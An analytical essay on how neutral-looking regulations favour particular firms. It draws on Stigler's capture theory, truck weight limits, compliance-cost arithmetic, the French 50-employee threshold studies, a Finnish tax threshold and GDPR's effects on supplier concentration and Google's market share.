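# Structural bias in regulatory design: how neutral-looking rules come to favour particular parties

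## What it means for a neutral-looking rule to be biased

A regulation can apply the same test to everyone, name no company, and still move business from one group of firms to another. American states' limits on truck weight are an early example. Trucks began to carry freight between cities in the 1920s, and by the early 1930s every state capped their size and weight. Heavy trucks wear out roads, so the caps had an obvious purpose, but they also limited how much freight a trucker could win from a railroad. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on a truck that served one railroad station and only 7,000 pounds on one that served two or more. The lower limit therefore applied to trucks that competed with the train by running between stations, not to those that brought goods to it.

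George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), tested whether the railroads' interests helped explain truck weight limits in all 48 states. Trucks beat trains most easily on short trips, so he expected the tightest limits where the average rail haul was short, and he found them there. For four-wheel trucks, the limit was about 2,900 pounds higher for each extra 100 miles of average rail haul, after allowing for road quality and the number of trucks on farms. Limits were also higher where roads were better, as one would expect if they existed to protect roads. The three factors together accounted for half of the variation between states. For six-wheel trucks they accounted for only a quarter, and the link with road quality was too weak to distinguish from chance. The results suggest that the limits reflected both damage to roads and the railroads' interests, but they don't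 prove that railroads wrote the limits, because states with long rail hauls also differ from the others in other ways.

### Wording, aim and effect

"Neutral" can describe a rule's wording, its aim or its effect. A rule is neutral in wording if its text names no party and applies the same test to everyone. A "neutral-looking rule" is neutral in this sense, but may not be neutral in aim or effect. A rule is neutral in aim if its makers were not trying to help anyone in particular, and neutral in effect if it does not change how the affected parties stand relative to each other. The Texas limit is neutral in wording, but almost certainly not in aim, and it is not neutral in effect.

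Political philosophers have argued about these tests for decades. Patten's *Liberal Neutrality* (2012) is about how a state should treat rival religions and ways of life, but his objections to the two obvious tests also apply to rules for firms. Judging by intention counts too many policies as neutral. A government might make the majority's church official only because it expects citizens to obey a state tied to their church. Most people would still call the policy non-neutral, even though the government has not judged which religion is true.

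Judging a rule by its effects has the opposite fault, because almost no rule passes. Patten imagines a town that opens a field to any team sport. The softball players benefit at once, but the few cricketers still cannot raise a team, even though they have the same right to use the field. Even the basic liberties fail, because dull and unpopular ways of life lose followers once people are free to leave them.

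Every rule also affects firms unequally, because compliance costs money and firms differ in size, technology, location and profit margin. A lawmaker who wanted equal effects would have to write a separate rule for each firm, giving up neutral wording. Unequal effects alone therefore cannot be an objection to a rule.

Patten proposes looking at the policy itself and asking whether it accommodates rival ways of life equally. Taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and the goods that another needs at 25% is unequal treatment, whatever the motive, and even if nobody changes what they do. He treats this kind of neutrality as a weighty reason that can be outweighed by others. He also shows why general wording is a weak defence. A tax-funded lacrosse stadium is open to anyone who takes up lacrosse, but people who dislike lacrosse still pay for it. Similarly, an exemption for firms with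 more than 5,000 employees is open to any firm that grows that large, but this is little help to smaller firms.

### Structural bias

Structural bias is a predictable advantage that a rule's design gives an identifiable group, when the rule's purpose does not require that advantage and an equally protective design would avoid it. A firm that happened to buy the right machine a year before a new standard was lucky, because nobody could have predicted its advantage from the rule's design. But anyone reading the Texas limit could have predicted that railroads would gain, and protecting roads did not require that advantage, because road wear does not depend on how many stations a truck visits.

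Open discrimination is easier to spot than structural bias because the favoured or disfavoured party appears in the text, as in a tariff that taxes foreign steel but not domestic steel. Regulatory capture, in which regulated parties influence the people who make or enforce the rules, is one possible cause of structural bias. But a legislature that nobody lobbied can write a biased rule through carelessness, and a captured agency can favour the parties that influence it without one, for instance by not inspecting them.

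Structural bias is harder to distinguish from an unequal burden that reflects unequal risk. An ordinary weight limit falls entirely on the owners of heavy trucks, which is fair because heavy trucks do the damage. Other cases are less clear. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's view that even beneficial safety rules can weaken competition. Large drug companies can afford to prove a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can, and the costs of the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to exit.

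Neither fact settles whether the rules are biased. A small company's drug can poison people as easily as a large company's, so if nobody can make the trials cheaper without weakening the evidence, the burden is unequal but justified. The banking rules seem easier to challenge, because the failure of one small bank usually threatens the financial system less than that of a very large one. If lighter duties for small banks would have kept the system just as safe, the extra burden on those banks was a structural bias.

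### The choice of baseline

A rule gives a group an advantage only relative to some alternative. That alternative could be no rule at all or another rule that protects equally well, and the choice between them may change even which group the rule favours.

The American oil import quotas that Stigler discusses were publicly justified on the grounds of national defence, because the country would need its own oil in a war. Compared with free imports, the quotas helped domestic oil producers and cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. But keeping those producers in business was the declared purpose, so helping them was part of the goal. A tariff high enough to keep out the same amount of oil would have helped them just as much, as Stigler notes. Under a tariff, though, the treasury would have collected the difference in price between domestic oil and cheaper foreign oil, which under the quotas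 went to the refiners who held import rights. Compared with the tariff, the quotas therefore favoured those refiners in a way that national defence did not require.

The allocation among refiners also favoured the smaller ones. In the second half of 1959, the smallest refineries received import rights equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received 3.8%. The largest refiners also got only about three quarters of the quota they had held under an earlier voluntary plan. The same rule therefore left them better off than a tariff would have, but worse off than they had been under the voluntary plan.

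Structural bias is defined by comparing a rule with an alternative that protects equally well. Comparing a rule with no rule helps show its incidence (who bears the costs and who gains), but using that comparison to test for bias would mean calling every safety rule that costs small firms money biased. The drawback of the stricter test is that somebody has to produce the alternative and show that it protects as well, and people will disagree about that.

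*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues that laws written for particular technologies, including AI, entrench incumbents, and that the general law of contract, fraud and compensation for harm can already govern new technology without them. The incumbents' advantage is a structural bias if the general law protects people equally well. But courts mostly act after the harm, and if that makes the general law less protective, Dickinson has compared the new laws with a weaker rule, and the advantage may simply come with the added protection.

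### Fixed and proportional costs

The simplest way for a uniform duty to fall unevenly is through a fixed compliance cost, which does not grow in proportion to a firm's size. A rule that requires every firm in a market to run a testing programme costing $5 million a year imposes such a cost, whereas a charge of 1% of revenue does not.

| | Firm with $50 million in revenue | Firm with $5 billion in revenue |
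|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost of $5 million | 10% of revenue | 0.1% of revenue |
| Charge of 1% of revenue | $0.5 million | $50 million |

The fixed cost can leave the large firm richer than it was before the rule. Suppose the small firm closes and the large one wins 60% of its sales, or $30 million a year. At a 20% margin, those sales bring in $6 million, so after paying $5 million to comply, the large firm is $1 million a year better off. Under the 1% charge, the small firm pays only $0.5 million and has far less reason to close. Even if it did close and the same customers moved, the large firm would earn the extra $6 million but pay a little over $50 million.

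The result depends on several assumptions, and the most fragile is that the small firm closes. If the small firm also earned a margin of 20%, it would make $10 million a year, pay the $5 million, and stay open. It runs at a loss only if its margin was below 10% before the rule. If it stays open and keeps its customers, the large firm has lost $5 million and gained nothing. If it closes, its customers must also move to the large firm rather than to other firms. At a 20% margin, the large firm breaks even when it wins half of the closed firm's sales, so with 40% it ends up $1 million worse off. But the large firm pays for compliance only once, no matter how many rivals close, so it would gain $55 million if ten such small firms closed.

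A fixed compliance cost weighs more on a small firm than on a large one, but that alone does not make it a structural bias. Proportional charges also affect firms unequally. A charge of 1% of revenue takes a twentieth of the profit of a firm with a 20% margin and half the profit of a grocer with a 2% margin. It also matters whether the rule's purpose requires the fixed cost. The purpose requires a $5 million safety programme if no firm could make its product safe for less, but not if a firm with fewer products to test could achieve the same result for $500,000.

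### Why a firm might want a costly rule

In the two-firm example, the large firm gains only because its rival closes. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed that a dominant firm can profit from its competitors' higher costs even when they all stay in business. If a mandatory standard adds to the cost of each unit smaller rivals make, they cut output, and the dominant firm can raise its price or market share straight away, without first selling at a loss as it would to drive them out by underpricing. A uniform rule can have this effect. In the coal-industry case *Pennington*, one analysis held that an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small, labour-intensive producers than for the dominant firms, which relied more on machinery.

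The strategy pays if the price at which the dominant firm can sell its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. For a small change, Salop and Scheffman's condition comes to:

ΔAC / ΔMC < 1 / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × η))

Here ΔAC is the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, ΔMC is the rise in rivals' cost of making one more unit, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, and η is the percentage by which rivals expand output in response to the same rise. With a market share of 60%, ε at 0.5 and η at 2, the right-hand side is about 0.62. The dominant firm gains as long as the rule raises its average cost by less than 62 cents for every dollar it adds to rivals' cost of making one more unit.

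Salop and Scheffman's later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), explicitly treats regulation as one of these costs, and its results are more mixed. The price can fall. If newcomers cannot enter and the price rises enough, the smaller rivals' profits can also rise, and customers pay for everyone's gain. The $5 million programme is also a fixed cost, and Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that the traditional theory concerned variable costs, which rise with output. A fixed cost does not change what it costs to make one more unit, so a small firm that stays open has no direct reason to cut its output. The large firm's gain therefore depends much more on a rival leaving or a newcomer staying out.

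Stigler's theory tries to explain why a legislature would pass such a rule. He argued that industries demand regulation and political parties supply it in return for votes and resources, so that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Each voter loses too little from any one measure to find it worth studying, while the industry has a strong reason to organise. He expected industries to prefer limits on new entrants to cash subsidies, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy, and he pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the phrase "regulatory capture" never appears in the article, although readers now identify it with the idea. A ProMarket retrospective fifty years later listed overclaiming first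 among the article's weaknesses. That seems right, since Stigler's own test of occupational licensing gave weak results, with more than half of the estimated effects too uncertain to count as evidence. His theory also does not imply that the largest firms win. He thought small firms have more influence in politics than in the market and "will almost always" receive larger quotas than efficiency would justify, so evidence is needed to show which firms lobby for regulation.

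## A size threshold: French labour law at 50 employees

Stigler expected small firms to do better out of regulation than their share of the market would suggest, and French labour law may be an example. Between 1995 and 2007, the years covered by the best-known study of the subject, a French firm took on a long list of new duties when it reached 50 employees. According to Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, the firm had to:

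- set up a works council, which represents staff to management, with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll
- set up a committee on health, safety and working conditions
- report the details of every employment contract to the authorities each month
- create a profit-sharing plan
- accept a union representative if its workers wanted one
- carry out a formal professional assessment of each worker over 45.

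It also became more liable for workplace accidents and faced higher costs if it dismissed ten or more people at once.

Many French firms stayed just below the threshold, at 49 employees. *Size-Dependent Regulations, Firm Size Distribution, and Reallocation* (Gourio and Roys, 2013) counts 9,916 cases of a firm with exactly 49 employees in pooled French records for 1994–2000, but only 4,140 with 50. Economists call such an excess of firms just below a threshold "bunching". Firms with 49 employees were also more likely to stay the same size. About 34% of them had the same number of employees a year later, compared with 17% of firms with 40 employees and 11% of firms with 59.

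### How the model works

Bunching shows that firms avoided the threshold, but not what the duties cost or who paid for them. To estimate both, Garicano and colleagues used a model in which people differ in how well they manage. Better managers get more out of the same workers, so they run larger firms. Each extra worker adds less to output than the last, because a manager's attention is limited. People who would earn more as employees than as managers become employees.

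A manager of ability α who hires n workers at wage w makes a profit of:

αn^θ − wn, with up to 49 workers

αn^θ − τwn − F, with 50 or more

Here θ is a number below 1 that measures how slowly returns diminish as a firm adds workers, τ is the factor by which the duties raise the cost of every worker (not just the fiftieth), and F is a fixed cost.

When the duties come into force, managers who would have employed slightly more than 49 people stop at 49, because the extra workers would not produce enough to cover the cost of the duties. The most able managers still run much larger firms and pay for the duties, but they too hire fewer people than they otherwise would. This lower demand for workers reduces wages throughout the economy. Firms that would have had fewer than 49 employees anyway don't pay for the duties but benefit from the lower wages, so they hire more people and make more profit.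 Some employees leave to start small firms of their own.

The cost estimate comes from the number of firms of each size. In most countries this number follows a power law, which means that it is proportional to n^−β and forms a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. In French manufacturing, β is about 1.8, but the line breaks at 50 employees. There are too many firms just below the threshold and too few between 50 and 58. Beyond that, the line continues at the same slope but at a lower level. In the model, the number of firms at each of these larger sizes is lower by a factor of:

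T = τ^(−(β − 1) / (1 − θ))

Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties cost the same as a 2.3% tax on labour, so τ is 1.023. With θ at 0.8, T is about 0.91, which means there are about 9% fewer firms at each size than if the line for smaller firms continued.

The tax records cover about 2.2 million firms a year, but the main estimate uses 41,067 manufacturers with 10 to 1,000 employees in 2000. Other years gave similar results, but the estimate is much more sensitive to θ, whose value comes from earlier research. The same 9% drop implies a tax of 1.7% if θ is 0.85 and 5.9% if it is 0.5.

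The estimated fixed cost was negative, about −0.94 of one worker's annual wage. Together, the fixed and variable costs come to about a fifth of an annual wage for a firm with 50 employees and about 1.4 annual wages for a firm with 100. Garicano and colleagues suggest that collecting the required information may help firms run more efficiently, but they did not test this. On their estimate, the French duties differ from the $5 million testing programme in the earlier example because most of their cost grows with the size of the firm.

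### Who gained and who lost

The gains and losses depend on how far wages can fall. France has a high minimum wage, and collective agreements cover about 90% of its workers, so Garicano and colleagues assume in their main case that wages fall only 70% as much as they would in a fully flexible market. The rest of the adjustment comes through unemployment.

| Effect of the duties | Fully flexible wages | Main case |
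|---|---|---|
| Profits of small firms | +7.2% | +5.0% |
| Profits of firms that stop at 49 | +6.1% | +3.9% |
| Profits of large firms | −1.2% | −3.3% |
| Workers' expected wages | −1.8% | −3.9% |
| Cost of compliance, share of GDP | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Lost output, share of GDP | 0.02% | 2.1% |

Small firms gain in both cases, while workers and large firms lose. The usual worry is that regulation favours large firms over small ones, and here the reverse happens. It is also odd that workers lose from a law meant to help them. But the small firms' gain is calculated from the model, not observed in their profits, and it follows from the assumption that the duties push wages down.

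The output loss in the main case is also doubtful. Garicano and colleagues chose the 70% figure for wage flexibility so that the duties would raise unemployment by 2.6 percentage points, the whole difference between structural unemployment in France and in the United States. That is nearly a third of French structural unemployment, which seems far too much to attribute to one threshold when the two countries' labour markets differ in many other ways. Two other methods of measuring wage flexibility gave similar figures, 67% and 62%, but these imply that the threshold causes even more unemployment. This suggests that the problem lies in the model and not just in the choice of 70%.

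The 1.3% cost of compliance is a loss only if the duties benefit nobody. Garicano and colleagues reasoned that workers who valued works councils and safety committees would accept slightly lower pay in return. Average pay did not dip at firms above the 50-employee threshold, so they concluded that workers placed little value on the duties. This is weak evidence, because minimum wages and collective agreements would make it hard for firms to lower pay even if workers did value them. Some benefits would not affect pay at all. Garicano and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that a safety committee that prevents accidents may save the public health system money.

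### A recurring cost or a one-off cost

Gourio and Roys studied the same threshold and reached a very different estimate. They suspected that much of the cost was the time a manager spends learning the rules, which a firm has to do only once. If so, firms that had already been well above 50 employees should have less reason to avoid crossing the threshold again. In the full data, 2.4 times as many firms had 49 employees as had 50, but among firms that had previously had more than 55 employees, the ratio was 1.47. They estimated a one-off cost of about one average annual wage, plus a payroll tax of 0.04%.

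Garicano and colleagues replied that firms with 50 or more employees at some point in the previous five years still had a marked tendency to stay at 49. A purely one-off cost would give them no reason to stay there. Both findings are compatible with a cost that is partly one-off and partly recurring, and I would not put much weight on either estimate of the split.

Their estimates of the damage also differ much more than they need to. Gourio and Roys calculated that removing the rule would raise output by 0.27% if the number of firms stayed the same, but by only 0.02–0.03% if it could change. Garicano and colleagues report a headline loss of 3.4% of GDP, but most of it comes from assuming rigid wages and counting compliance as waste. With flexible wages, they estimate lost output at 0.02%.

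How the cost varies with firm size matters more for whether the exemption is fair. Governments usually exempt small firms because compliance would cost them too much relative to their sales. On Gourio and Roys's estimate, the cost is a one-off equal to one annual wage, which is 2% of a year's payroll for a firm with 50 employees but 10% for a firm with 10, so the exemption spares small firms a much heavier burden. If the cost grows with payroll instead, a firm with 30 employees could bear it about as easily as a firm with 300. The exemption would then look like a structural bias towards small firms, since protecting workers does not require it.

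Starting the duties abruptly at 50 employees is hard to defend on either estimate. Phasing them in between, say, 40 and 80 employees could protect a similar number of workers while giving firms much less reason to stop at 49.

### Under-reported headcounts

Some firms that declared 49 employees may have had more. *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022) compared the headcounts that employers declared for tax with headcounts rebuilt from individual workers' social security records. The declared figures showed a peak at 49 and a lasting drop in the number of firms above it, but the rebuilt figures showed neither. The paper concluded that a large proportion of employers manipulated the size they declared. A related policy brief, *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (Askenazy, Breda and colleagues,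 2022), also found that a significant proportion of companies deliberately under-reported their size.

This is a serious problem for the 2.3% estimate, which depends on the lasting drop as well as the peak. Garicano and colleagues doubted that cheating could explain their results. Employers who lied risked heavy fines and prison, and France had about one inspector for every 100 firms with ten or more employees. Garicano and colleagues also found a drop in payroll records, though it was less clear than in the tax data. Investment per worker rose just below the threshold, as it would if firms were buying machines instead of hiring.

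But under-reporting could produce that last pattern too. A firm that has 53 workers and declares 49 will appear to invest and produce more per worker than it does. If many firms did this, the threshold distorted employment less than the model implies, and part of the advantage went to firms willing to misstate their size. Their workers would have lost the protection of the duties even though the firms still had at least 50 workers.

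Both models also use data from before France reformed its thresholds in 2019, so their estimates describe the older rules.

### How the effect accumulates

Bunching captures only the firms just below a threshold at a given moment. But a firm that stops growing this year starts next year smaller than it would have been, and is less likely to become large later. Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju (2026), in *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers*, call a threshold that keeps deterring firms in this way a growth barrier.

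Their simplest model has only small and large firms. In each period, a small firm becomes large with probability q, and a large firm becomes small with probability h. A threshold deters a fraction p of the small firms that would have grown, so the probability of becoming large falls to (1 − p)q. In the long run, the share of large firms is:

(1 − p)q / ((1 − p)q + h)

Suppose q is 0.10, h is 0.05 and p is 0.3. Without the threshold, two thirds of firms are large. In the first period after the threshold takes effect, the share of all firms that move from small to large falls from 3.3% to 2.3%, while 3.3% still move from large to small. The share of large firms therefore falls by one percentage point in that period, then keeps falling more slowly.

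| Periods since the threshold began | Share of large firms |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.7% |
| 1 | 65.7% |
| 5 | 62.7% |
| 10 | 60.7% |
| 20 | 59.0% |
| Long run | 58.3% |

About half of the fall comes within five periods. Anyone who measured the effect after one period would find only an eighth of it.

Jysmä and colleagues tested the idea on a Finnish payroll tax. From 1973 to 2009, firms paid a rate about 2.5 percentage points higher if their annual depreciation (the amount they wrote off for wear on machines, buildings and other capital) exceeded a threshold, €50,500 in its final years, and was at least 10% of their labour costs. To estimate p, the researchers compared the growth of firms just below the threshold with that of smaller firms, and found that about 18% of the firms that would have crossed it held back. They used this figure and data from 2005–2007 to calculate how many firms of each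 size there would have been without the threshold. The result closely matched the actual numbers in 2011–2013, after Finland had abolished the threshold.

They conclude that the threshold reduced the number of firms above it by 18%, with shortfalls even among firms more than eight times that size. The 18% appears to come from the model. Comparing the actual share of firms above the threshold before and after the repeal, within the range used for their main results, gives about 13%. Some of the difference may arise because the number of larger firms was still recovering several years after the repeal.

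Garicano and colleagues took the lower line above 58 employees as strong evidence of a cost that firms pay on every worker, because a fixed cost would not produce it in their model. In Jysmä and colleagues' model, however, a growth barrier produces the same drop even if the cost is fixed. Deterring about 9% of the French firms that would otherwise have crossed the threshold would be enough. This explanation would make the 2.3% figure too high, and would fit better with Gourio and Roys's finding that the recurring cost was small.

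### Why standard comparisons missed the effect

Researchers usually measure the effect of a repeal with a difference-in-differences comparison. They take the average change among firms above the threshold after the repeal and subtract the average change among firms below it. In Finland, this comparison showed almost no effect on employment or value added.

The trouble is that some firms that had been holding back below the threshold moved above it when it disappeared. Jysmä and colleagues call these firms switchers. They were smaller than the firms already above the threshold, so their arrival lowered that group's average just as its existing members were growing.

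Suppose firms above the threshold have 20 workers each and firms below it have 10. After the repeal, the group above consists of 87 firms that were already there and 13 switchers, and all have grown by 10%. The 87 now have 22 workers each and the switchers have 11, so the group's average is 20.57. The standard comparison gives a gain of 0.57 workers per firm, but the true average gain is 1.87.

The corrected estimator adds back the difference:

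true effect = standard estimate + (share of switchers × gap between the groups before the repeal)

In the example, the correction is 0.13 × 10, or 1.3 workers, which brings the estimate to exactly 1.87. Researchers cannot identify individual switchers, but they can infer the switchers' share from the rise in the proportion of firms above the threshold.

With this correction, Jysmä and colleagues found that the threshold had lowered employment, capital and value added by about 10% among the firms it affected. They also estimated that the extra tax revenue from larger firms was about 2.3 times the revenue the government gave up through the repeal, compared with 0.1 times under the standard method.

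But the correction accounts for about nine tenths of the estimated effect on employment, so the estimate depends heavily on the correction's assumptions. The most doubtful assumption is that switchers were, on average, like the other firms below the threshold. Firms about to cross it were probably larger than the others, in which case the correction is too big. Jysmä and colleagues argue that switchers came from a wide range of firms, and found that the mix of firms below the threshold changed only moderately after the repeal.

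False reporting seems to be less of a problem than in France. Company accounts, which outside auditors check for about 90% of the firms, showed much the same pattern of depreciation as tax records, and owners did not appear to be splitting their firms to stay below the threshold.

The Finnish percentages are still a poor guide to the size of the French effect. A firm can keep its depreciation down by delaying the purchase of a machine, whereas a French firm at 49 employees has to avoid hiring. The Finnish rule also imposed a higher tax rate rather than the list of duties in the French rule. The estimator assumes that the repeal did not affect firms that stayed below the threshold, so it cannot show whether those firms had been gaining from cheaper labour, as the French model predicts.

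## One duty for everyone: the EU's data protection regulation

French labour law favours small firms by exempting them, but the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce on 25 May 2018, exempts hardly anyone. It covers firms in the EU and foreign firms that target people there, and a ten-person software company has largely the same duties as Google.

The regulation treats any information about a person as personal data, including a cookie, the small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. Johnson (2022), in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review that the National Bureau of Economic Research funded, sets out what firms must do with such data. They must:

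- have a legal basis for each use, such as the person's consent, a contract, or an interest of the firm's own that does not override the person's privacy
- use as little data as possible, and encrypt it
- let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data
- audit how they handle data, and appoint someone to oversee it
- tell the regulator about a data breach within 72 hours.

Consent must be an active choice, so a pre-ticked box does not count. A website must also name every outside company that will receive the data. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. For any firm with revenue below €500 million, the maximum is therefore €20 million, so a firm with revenue of €10 million could in theory owe twice its annual revenue.

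### How the same duties could favour large firms

Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, and a large firm can spread it over more revenue. The size of this advantage depends on the size of the cost. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) estimates that firms reacted to the GDPR as if data had become 20% more expensive. Because data makes up a small part of most firms' costs, this raised total production costs by only 0.1–0.5%.

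Well-known companies may also get consent more easily, because people are more willing to say yes to a name they recognise. Each request also takes some effort. In *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, Chen, Frey and Presidente (2022) describe a theoretical result in which this effort leads a customer who wants several products to prefer consenting once, to a large firm that sells them all, rather than separately to several specialists.

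Small firms can also lose business customers. Most websites rely on outside suppliers to sell advertising space, count visitors or show videos, and these suppliers often receive data about the visitors. Under the GDPR, the website shares responsibility for what happens to that data. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2019 European Court of Justice ruling that a website with an embedded Facebook "like" button was jointly responsible with Facebook for the data processing the two had jointly determined. A website with a dozen suppliers cannot inspect all their systems, so the safest course may be to keep the well-known ones and drop the rest. A small supplier could then lose customers even if it complied with the law, because they cannot easily check.

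### Fewer suppliers and a larger share for Google

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the suppliers of more than 27,000 popular websites. An earlier version, Johnson and Shriver's *Privacy & market concentration* (2020), describes the method. The researchers selected the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, in the United States, in Canada and worldwide. A program opened each site in a browser that appeared to be in France and logged every outside company the page contacted. The program ran just before enforcement began and then repeatedly until the end of 2018. The Marketing Science Institute and a George Mason University programme on privacy funded the study.

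In the first week, the average number of suppliers per site fell from 14.44 to 12.35, or about 15%. To find out whether small suppliers lost more than large ones, the researchers used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. It is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and two equal firms score 50² + 50², or 5,000. The researchers had no sales figures, so they defined a supplier's share as its percentage of all links between websites and suppliers. Suppose a market has one large supplier and four small ones:

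| | Links before | Share before | Links after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supplier | 60 | 60% | 56 | 70% |
| Each small supplier | 10 | 10% | 6 | 7.5% |
| All suppliers | 100 | 100% | 80 | 100% |
| Index | 4,000 | | 5,125 | |

Every supplier loses customers, but the index rises by 28% because the small suppliers lose a greater proportion of theirs than the large one does. If each had lost a fifth of its customers, the index would have stayed at 4,000.

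Much the same happened to the real suppliers in the week after enforcement began:

| Type of supplier | Change in number per site | Index before | Index after | Change in index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising | −24% | 348 | 436 | +25% |
| Hosting | −10% | 1,892 | 1,936 | +2% |
| Audience measurement | −11% | 4,116 | 4,355 | +6% |
| Social media | −12% | 4,251 | 4,412 | +4% |
| All suppliers | −15% | 146 | 171 | +17% |

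The 17% rise is only 25 points on the concentration index, and it comes from treating companies that do not compete, such as video hosts and advertising exchanges, as one market. The figures for each type of company are more informative. The index rose by 239 points in audience measurement and by 161 in social media, both of which were already highly concentrated. For comparison, American regulators at the time looked more closely at mergers that would raise the index by about 100 points. Two of the smallest categories, customer-service chat and "native" advertising (advertisements that resemble the articles around them), became slightly less concentrated.

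Google's services rose from 28.8% to 31.9% of all links, and Facebook rose from 3.4% to 3.6%, even though both lost customers. Facebook, for example, fell from half of all sites to 45%. Without these two companies, the index would have fallen from 46 to 43, so large suppliers in general did not gain on small ones.

### The effect faded, except in advertising

Within two weeks, websites were adding suppliers again. By the end of 2018, the average number per site and the index for all suppliers had both returned to their levels before enforcement. In advertising, which the published paper describes as the category that regulators scrutinised most, the index was still 6.3% above its starting level, about a quarter of the initial rise.

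Johnson and Shriver suggest that websites may have become less afraid of fines when regulators issued few, or that the industry may have kept growing. They put more weight on the first week's figures, arguing that these better indicate what would happen under strict enforcement. This is a forecast, though, and the lasting effect in advertising supports it only modestly. Advertising also lost the most suppliers at first, so one would expect it to take longest to recover.

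Peukert and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. This gave them a year of data from before enforcement, whereas Johnson and Shriver had a single scan. They also found that the number of suppliers fell briefly and then resumed its earlier rise, but websites' use of cookies from outside companies stayed lower. Google's market share rose significantly, while every other supplier's share fell or showed no change. The two studies' findings therefore match for Google but not for Facebook.

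### Why websites kept Google

When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor and then dropped one of them, it kept Google 98.9% of the time. In the same situation, sites kept Google's audience measurement service 93.5% of the time and, in social media, Facebook 87.2% of the time. But they kept Taboola, the largest supplier of native advertising, only 21.7% of the time.

Privacy law seems to have caused the shift. Johnson and Shriver found that the index rose by 24% among suppliers that probably handled personal data, but by only 5% among the others. Consent seems to have mattered much less. The index rose by 17.8% on sites with a known tool for collecting consent and by 16.8% on sites without one. But only 7% of sites had such a tool, the program never clicked on a consent notice, and sites generally contacted their suppliers without waiting for an answer. The study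 therefore could not have detected visitors refusing companies they had never heard of, so consent may still have helped large firms.

The most likely explanation is therefore that websites themselves chose larger suppliers, though not necessarily because they distrusted small ones. Johnson and Shriver speculate that large suppliers offered a better product or better compliance. A website that wants fewer suppliers for legal reasons will keep the ones it finds most useful, which may have been Google's. Google had also stayed out of the industry's shared system for passing on visitors' consent choices, which pressured websites to choose between Google and its rivals. Google's decision to stay out, which the GDPR did not require, may explain part of the 98.9%.

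### Profits, innovation and apps

In the best-known study of profits, *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, Oxford researchers Frey and Presidente (2024) examined 276,638 firms with patents in 31 countries outside the EU, with funding from the bank Citi. They measured the exposure of each industry in each country by its sales to EU consumers in 2010, then compared how profits changed after 2018 in more and less exposed industries. Across all firms, they found no clear effect. In technology, greater exposure was associated with a 2.1% fall in profits and no change in sales. The fall in profits was no longer statistically significant from 2019. One-off expenses rose by more than a fifth while ordinary operating expenses did not rise, which suggests that firms paid much of the cost only once.

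The results on firm size depend on how size is measured. When Frey and Presidente divided firms by sales, small and large firms did equally badly. When they used the number of employees, the estimated loss was about two percentage points greater for small firms. When they used total assets, small firms had a statistically significant loss and large firms did not, although this alone does not show that the two groups differed. Frey and Presidente claim in their summary that smaller companies bore the main burden, but in the text they urge caution because the data over-represent large and productive firms. The study is also a poor guide to very small firms, since it covers only firms with patents and counts any below the national average as small.

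The estimates also shrank between versions. In 2022, Chen and colleagues reported that profits fell 8% across all exposed firms and almost twice that for small technology companies, with no significant effect on large technology companies. That version used a broader measure of exposure, and its sample included EU firms and was more than twice as large as the published version's. People still quote the 8% figure, but the published version found no clear effect on firms in general.

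In Germany, the effects on innovation were stronger among smaller and younger firms, though still small. *Innovation and the GDPR* (Martin and von Grafenstein, 2026) reviews work by the research centre ZEW on data up to 2020. Firms' sales of products new to the market fell by 0.9%, and their sales of products new only to the firm rose by 1.8%. Much of this change came from smaller and younger firms and from service firms. Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that the regulation has significantly harmed innovation in Europe, but they warn that several widely discussed papers have serious methodological flaws.

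Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that the number of apps in Google's app store fell after the GDPR. CNIL, the French data protection regulator, objects in its literature review *GDPR* (2025) that the result reflects Google's own actions in running the store. A company that controls a marketplace can remove products for its own reasons, and even when it is responding to the law, it may go further than the law requires. The decline also does not show whether large developers gained from it.

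### Problems with the evidence

The GDPR took effect across the EU on the same day, so the effects of any other shock to Europe in mid-2018 could be mistaken for effects of the law. Researchers usually deal with this by comparing Europe with another region, but the law also changed behaviour outside Europe. Peukert and colleagues found that websites with audiences outside the EU cut their suppliers too, so using those sites for comparison would make the law's effect look too small.

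Johnson and Shriver had no comparison group. This is a minor problem for the first week, because other data suggest that supplier numbers had been stable until the deadline, but a bigger one for the rest of 2018. If supplier numbers would have kept growing without the GDPR, as Peukert and colleagues' trend suggests, a return to the May level by December does not prove that the effect had disappeared.

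The law also changes what researchers can see. If 100 people visit a shop's website and 20 refuse to let it record them, its recorded traffic will fall by 20% even though nobody has stayed away. Studies that scan websites directly or use company accounts avoid this problem, but studies of traffic and online sales can be distorted by it.

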